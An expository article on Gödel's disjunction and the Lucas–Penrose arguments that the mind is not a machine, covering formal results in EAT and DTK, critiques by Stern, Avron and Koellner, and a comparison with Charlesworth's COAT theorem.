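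Gödel also concluded that if some program matches the mind, the mind can never be mathematically certain that everything on the program's list is true. With that certainty, the mind could prove that the program is consistent, which the program cannot prove, so the two would not match. Gödel remarked that a mind that matches a program might mistake its inability to understand itself for a sign that it has no limits.

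Gödel thought that either half of the disjunction would count against materialism. If no program matches the mind, the mind seems to be more than the brain, which he took to be a finite machine. If there are mathematical problems we can never solve, mathematics seems not to be our creation, because a creator would know everything about what he had made. Gödel believed that no machine matches the mind and that the mind can solve every mathematical problem, but he did not think he could prove either claim. Feferman's completeness theorem implies that a mind that could always recognise genuine ordinal notations could solve every problem in arithmetic.

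### The mathematics without the mind

William Reinhardt, a logician, stated a version of the disjunction that concerns only sets of statements. Let B be any set of true arithmetical statements. Then at least one of the following holds:

- B leaves out some true arithmetical statement.
- B contains every set of true arithmetical statements that a program can list, and always contains something more.

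If B leaves nothing out, it is the set of all true arithmetical statements. By Tarski's theorem, no formula of PA defines this set, but every set that a program can list is defined by some formula. So any set of truths that a program can list is only part of B.

This holds for every B, including the empty set and, if PA is sound, the set of theorems of PA. To get a result about people, we have to take B to be the set of statements the human mind can prove. Charlesworth objects that "provable by the human mind" is too vague for this. In *The Problematic Nature of Gödel’s Disjunctions and Lucas-Penrose’s Theses*, Avron (2020) objects that Gödel called the disjunction a "mathematically established fact", although mathematics cannot establish that "provable by the human mind" describes a definite set. Avron notes that the same argument gives a "disjunction" for all statements machines can prove,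 or for all statements provable in some sound and justified system.

### Lucas's argument

The philosopher John Lucas claimed more than Gödel did. In an article of 1961, he argued that the incompleteness theorems show that the mind is not a machine. Let Ann be the person in his argument:

1. Suppose a program lists exactly the arithmetical statements that Ann can prove. Call this system S.
2. Let G be the program that searches for an S-proof of "G never halts". If S is consistent, G never halts and S does not prove this.
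3. Ann can see that S is consistent. (Disputed.)
4. So Ann can prove that G never halts, which S cannot prove. This contradicts step 1.

Stern points out in *Penrose's New Argument and Paradox* that without step 3, Ann can prove only that if S is consistent, then G never halts. S proves this too, so she has no advantage over S. Putnam made this objection in 1960 to a similar argument by Ernest Nagel and James Newman.

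S may well be consistent, but Lucas's argument also requires Ann to know that it is, which can be very hard. Koellner gives the example of PA with the Riemann hypothesis as an extra axiom. The hypothesis, an unsolved conjecture about prime numbers, is equivalent to the claim that a certain program never halts. If it is false, PA refutes it, so the extended system is inconsistent. If it is true and PA is sound, the extended system is consistent. So anyone who knows whether this system is consistent also knows whether the Riemann hypothesis is true.

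The reply that an idealised Ann could in principle tell whether any system is consistent assumes what Lucas set out to prove. For every program P, PA plus "P never halts" is consistent exactly if P never halts, so Ann would be able to solve the halting problem, which no machine can do.

Ann can still prove more than many particular systems. Gödel pointed out that second-order arithmetic, which also deals with sets of numbers, proves PA consistent, third-order arithmetic proves second-order arithmetic consistent, and so on. If Ann can justify every system in this series, she can prove more than any one of them, but this does not imply that she can prove more than every consistent system.

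Another objection, made by the philosopher Paul Benacerraf in 1967, is that even if some program matches Ann, she may not know which one. Suppose she is certain that her own theorems are consistent, and somebody shows her the program for S. She can conclude that S is consistent only if she also knows that S proves the same statements she does.

Lucas might instead say that whatever machine we describe, he can name a truth that it does not prove. Cheng presents a result by Stanisław Krajewski that creates a problem for this if he uses a mechanical rule. Suppose a rule takes a program that lists the theorems of a system and, whenever that system is consistent, returns a statement that the system does not prove. The statements that the rule returns must then contradict one another:

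1. A program can list everything the rule returns, by applying the rule to all programs side by side.
2. If these statements were consistent, the rule, applied to this program, would return a statement that is not on the list.
3. But everything the rule returns is on the list.

The rule "say that G never halts" gives a false answer when S is inconsistent, because G then halts. To avoid this mistake, Lucas would have to recognise inconsistent systems in advance, and no program can do that for every system.

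### Knowing that one is a machine without knowing which

Reinhardt and others studied these arguments in formal theories with a symbol K for absolute provability. In one called EAT, for epistemic arithmetic with truth, "K A" means that the idealised mind can prove A. Its main principles are:

- The mind can prove every logical truth.
- If it can prove A and "if A, then B", it can prove B.
- If it can prove A, then A is true.
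- If it can prove A, it can prove that it can prove A.

EAT also contains the axioms of PA and the usual principles of truth, and the mind can prove all of EAT's axioms. Truth in EAT is "typed", meaning that the word "true" applies only to sentences that do not contain it, which prevents the liar paradox. K attaches directly to a sentence rather than to its code number, so EAT cannot construct a sentence that denies its own absolute provability.

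These principles describe an extremely powerful mind. Koellner points out that most logical truths have more symbols than there are fundamental particles in the observable universe. He uses the principles anyway because he wants to give Lucas's side every advantage. If Lucas's conclusion does not follow even for such a mind, that is stronger evidence against the argument.

Reinhardt proved Gödel's disjunction in EAT and distinguished three versions of the claim that the mind is a machine. A program "matches" the mind here if it lists exactly the arithmetical statements the mind can prove.

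| Claim | Consistent with EAT? | Who proved this |
|---|---|---|
| Some program matches the mind. | yes | Reinhardt |
| The mind can prove that some program matches it. | yes | Timothy Carlson |
| There is a particular program that the mind can prove matches it. | no | Reinhardt |

We can see why the last claim fails with a version of Lucas's argument:

1. Suppose the mind can prove that a program p matches it.
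2. By EAT's principles, the mind can prove that it does not prove 0 = 1.
3. So it can prove that p's system does not prove 0 = 1, which means that p's system is consistent.
4. Since p matches the mind, p's system proves this as well. By the second incompleteness theorem, it is inconsistent.
5. But everything that the mind can prove is true, so a system that matches it must be consistent. This is a contradiction.

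Step 3 works only if the mind can prove that p matches it. Otherwise, even if p does match, the mind can still prove that its own theorems do not include 0 = 1 but cannot turn this into a statement about p. Löb's theorem does not rule out this kind of self-trust, because the mind trusts "what I can prove" without knowing which program produces its theorems.

Carlson's theorem, which confirmed a conjecture of Reinhardt's, is more surprising because the mind can prove that it is a machine. Proving that it is some machine differs from proving which machine it is, just as knowing that some lottery ticket will win differs from knowing which one will. Koellner suggests that people who thought they had proved that the mind is not a machine may have confused the two.

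Cheng warns against expecting a mind that knows some program matches it to be able to search for that program, because by Rice's theorem no mechanical test can pick out all the matching programs. Rice's theorem alone would still allow the mind to recognise one particular match, but Reinhardt's result rules out a proof of this in EAT.

These results show that EAT's principles cannot refute the idea that the mind is a machine, but they do not show that the idea is true. EAT seems to cover everything Lucas assumed, so anyone who wants to reach his conclusion needs a further assumption about the mind.

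### Penrose's second argument

The mathematical physicist Roger Penrose defended an argument like Lucas's in 1989. He summed up its conclusion by saying that mathematicians do not use an algorithm that they can know to be sound. Gödel had already reached essentially this conclusion. It leaves open the possibility that mathematicians use a sound algorithm but cannot know that it is sound.

In 1994 Penrose published a second argument, which tries to avoid Benacerraf's objection. Ann does not have to know which system matches her. She only works out what would follow if a given system did:

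1. Suppose Ann can prove exactly what S proves. Call this supposition M.
2. Everything Ann can prove is true, so S is sound. M is also true, by supposition, so the system S′, which is S plus the axiom M, is sound too. (Disputed.)
3. Let G′ be the program that searches for an S′-proof of "G′ never halts". Since S′ is sound, G′ never halts and S′ does not prove this.
4. Ann has just shown that if M is true, G′ never halts. So this is one of the statements that she can prove. (Disputed.)
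5. By M, S proves the same statement. S′ has M as an axiom, so S′ proves that G′ never halts. This contradicts step 3.
6. So M is false. S could be any system, so no program lists exactly what Ann can prove.

Ann does not need to know at the outset that S is consistent, but she has to use two general principles about herself in a proof: whatever she can prove is true, and she can prove whatever follows from these principles. Each sounds reasonable, but together they are inconsistent, as John Myhill and Richard Montague showed in the 1960s. The sentence "Ann cannot prove this sentence" leads to the same paradox as Charlesworth's sentence about what humans can correctly prove. The first principle implies the sentence, so by the second Ann can prove it, even though it states that she cannot.

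David Chalmers and Stewart Shapiro were among those who noticed that the principles in Penrose's argument are inconsistent. Anything follows from inconsistent principles, including that Ann is a machine.

The principles could be repaired by applying them only to statements of arithmetic, but then steps 2 and 4 would no longer work, because M is about what Ann can prove and so is not a statement of arithmetic. Stern also considers excluding only the paradoxical sentences, but nobody has found a satisfactory way to separate these from the rest. Penrose would need a method that a program can carry out, because the argument begins by supposing that a program matches Ann.

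### Allowing truth to apply to itself

Gödel expected that a good solution to such paradoxes would lead to a clear proof that the mind is not a machine. To test this, logicians need a "type-free" theory, in which the word "true" can apply to sentences that contain it. EAT cannot be used because its truth predicate is typed.

*On the Question of Whether the Mind Can Be Mechanized, II* (Koellner, 2018) uses a theory called DTK, which adds principles about absolute provability to a type-free theory of truth by Feferman. Feferman's theory restricts the usual rules for truth to sentences that count as determinate. Penrose's argument can be stated in DTK but is not valid there. Koellner proved that DTK implies Gödel's disjunction but neither proves nor refutes either half of it. According to Cheng, this holds even if both halves concern only arithmetical statements.

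Koellner also found that stronger principles about absolute provability do not change the result, and argues that no plausible change to the theory of truth would help. This counts against Gödel's expectation, although nobody can survey every possible theory of truth. According to Cheng, Koellner concludes that the two halves either have no definite meaning or are about as good examples of absolutely undecidable statements as we are likely to find. He could not prove that "there are absolutely undecidable statements" is itself absolutely undecidable, because a proof of that would also prove the statement and so decide it.

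Stern asks whether any consistent theory of truth could support Penrose's steps. A careful reconstruction needs three principles about truth:

- If A, then A is true.
- If "if A, then B" and A are true, then B is true.
- A statement of arithmetic is true exactly if what it states is the case.

These already contradict one another in a theory with basic arithmetic. Stern concludes that Penrose relies on a naive idea of truth, the kind that leads to the liar paradox.

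But Stern also constructs an argument that is valid in a consistent theory. It uses KFC, a theory of truth that builds on work by Saul Kripke and Feferman, with the added principle that everything Ann can prove is true. Let L be the liar sentence, "L is not true".

1. Suppose Ann can prove exactly what S proves, where S uses ordinary logic.
2. S proves "L or not L", because ordinary logic proves every sentence of this form.
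3. So Ann can prove "L or not L", and it is therefore true.
4. In KFC, an "or" sentence is true only if one of its parts is true.
5. But KFC proves that neither L nor "not L" is true. So S does not match Ann.

Stern does not find this convincing, because it depends on a pathological feature of KFC. The theory proves "L or not L" and also proves that this sentence is not true. The argument also doesn't show that Ann is superior to machines, because what separates her from every ordinary system is that she cannot prove "L or not L", which even a very simple machine can prove.

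*A Note on Gödel's First Disjunct Formalised in DTK System* (Corradini and Galvan, 2024) discusses a restricted version of the claim that no program matches the mind. Under certain conditions, a version of Penrose's second argument in DTK shows that the set of statements a formal system proves must differ from the set that people can know. The system may prove less than people can know, but it may also prove more, in which case people cannot determine whether it is consistent. So even a successful proof that the mind is not a machine, in this sense, might not rule out a machine that proves everything we can and more.

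### Whose mind, and when?

Avron argues that the phrase "the human mind" hides most of the difficulties. Mathematicians do not all accept the same principles. Suppose one is certain of an axiom that says extremely large infinite sets exist, while Penrose has doubts about it. This mathematician can conclude that ZFC with the axiom is consistent, but Penrose cannot. By Penrose's own reasoning, the two minds differ in what they can prove about arithmetic, so we cannot treat them as one.

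A claim about what a single person can prove has to specify a time. Avron imagines Lucas learning from new evidence that the statements he could have proved at some earlier time are exactly the theorems of a system S. Lucas can now accept that the program G for S never halts. This is not a contradiction, because he is only going beyond what he could prove earlier. Gödel objected to Turing that the mind is "not static, but constantly developing", but he did not apply this point to his own disjunction.

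A machine can develop too, so Avron thinks we should compare a person with a robot that learns from people and its surroundings. If a program reproduces the robot and everything it learns from, a program can list every theorem the robot ever proves. The incompleteness theorem applies to this whole list, as long as the theorems are consistent and contain PA. But if the robot learns from sources that no program reproduces, its own program does not determine the list. The same is true of a person, and Avron doubts that even an immortal Archimedes would have discovered Gödel's theorems without other mathematicians.

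It is also unclear what counts as proof. Some mathematicians are certain only of reasoning that avoids infinite collections, some accept all of ZFC, and others accept stronger axioms. Each standard makes a different set of statements provable. The disjunction can be defined separately for each standard, but it is then about that standard and no longer about the mind.

This criticism does not affect the results about EAT and DTK as mathematics. If their principles describe any real or ideal mind, the results apply to it. Koellner also doubts that the idealisation is justified, but he accepts it for the sake of argument.

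### Gödel's disjunction and the COAT theorem

Charlesworth's COAT theorem has the same "either … or" form as Gödel's disjunction, but it is only about an agent's first answers, so the question of what a mind could prove does not arise.

| | Gödel's disjunction | COAT theorem |
|---|---|---|
| What it is about | everything an idealised mind could prove | an agent's first answers to coded questions |
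| Correctness required | the mind's theorems must at least be consistent | none |
| First alternative | no program lists what the mind can prove | no program reproduces the agent's answers |
| Second alternative | the mind can neither prove nor refute some arithmetical statement | the agent gives a wrong answer or none to some two-choice halting question |
| The truth it fails to prove or choose | a search for a contradiction never halts | a diagonal program halts, or it never halts |

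The last row gives an example for the case where a program matches the mind or simulates the agent. Gödel used the statement that the mind's own system is consistent, which is always a claim that a program never halts. In the COAT theorem, the true statement can be either that the diagonal program halts or that it doesn't, because the program's behaviour depends on the agent's answer.

The second alternatives in Gödel's result and the COAT theorem are not equivalent. Suppose Ann can prove every arithmetical truth but carelessly answers one halting question wrong. Gödel's second alternative is false of her, because no problem in arithmetic is absolutely unsolvable for her, but the COAT theorem's second alternative is true.

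Suppose that PA is sound and that Ben can prove only what PA proves, but always guesses correctly when he has no proof. A program can list everything he can prove, and there are statements he can neither prove nor refute, so only Gödel's second alternative is true of him. However, only the first alternative of the COAT theorem is true of him, because he settles every halting question and so no program reproduces his answers.

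The COAT theorem therefore does not prove Gödel's disjunction with fewer assumptions. It is also harder to use in an argument like Lucas's. One could show that no program reproduces Ann's answers by showing that she settles every halting question, but a single mistake or unanswered question would mean that she does not.
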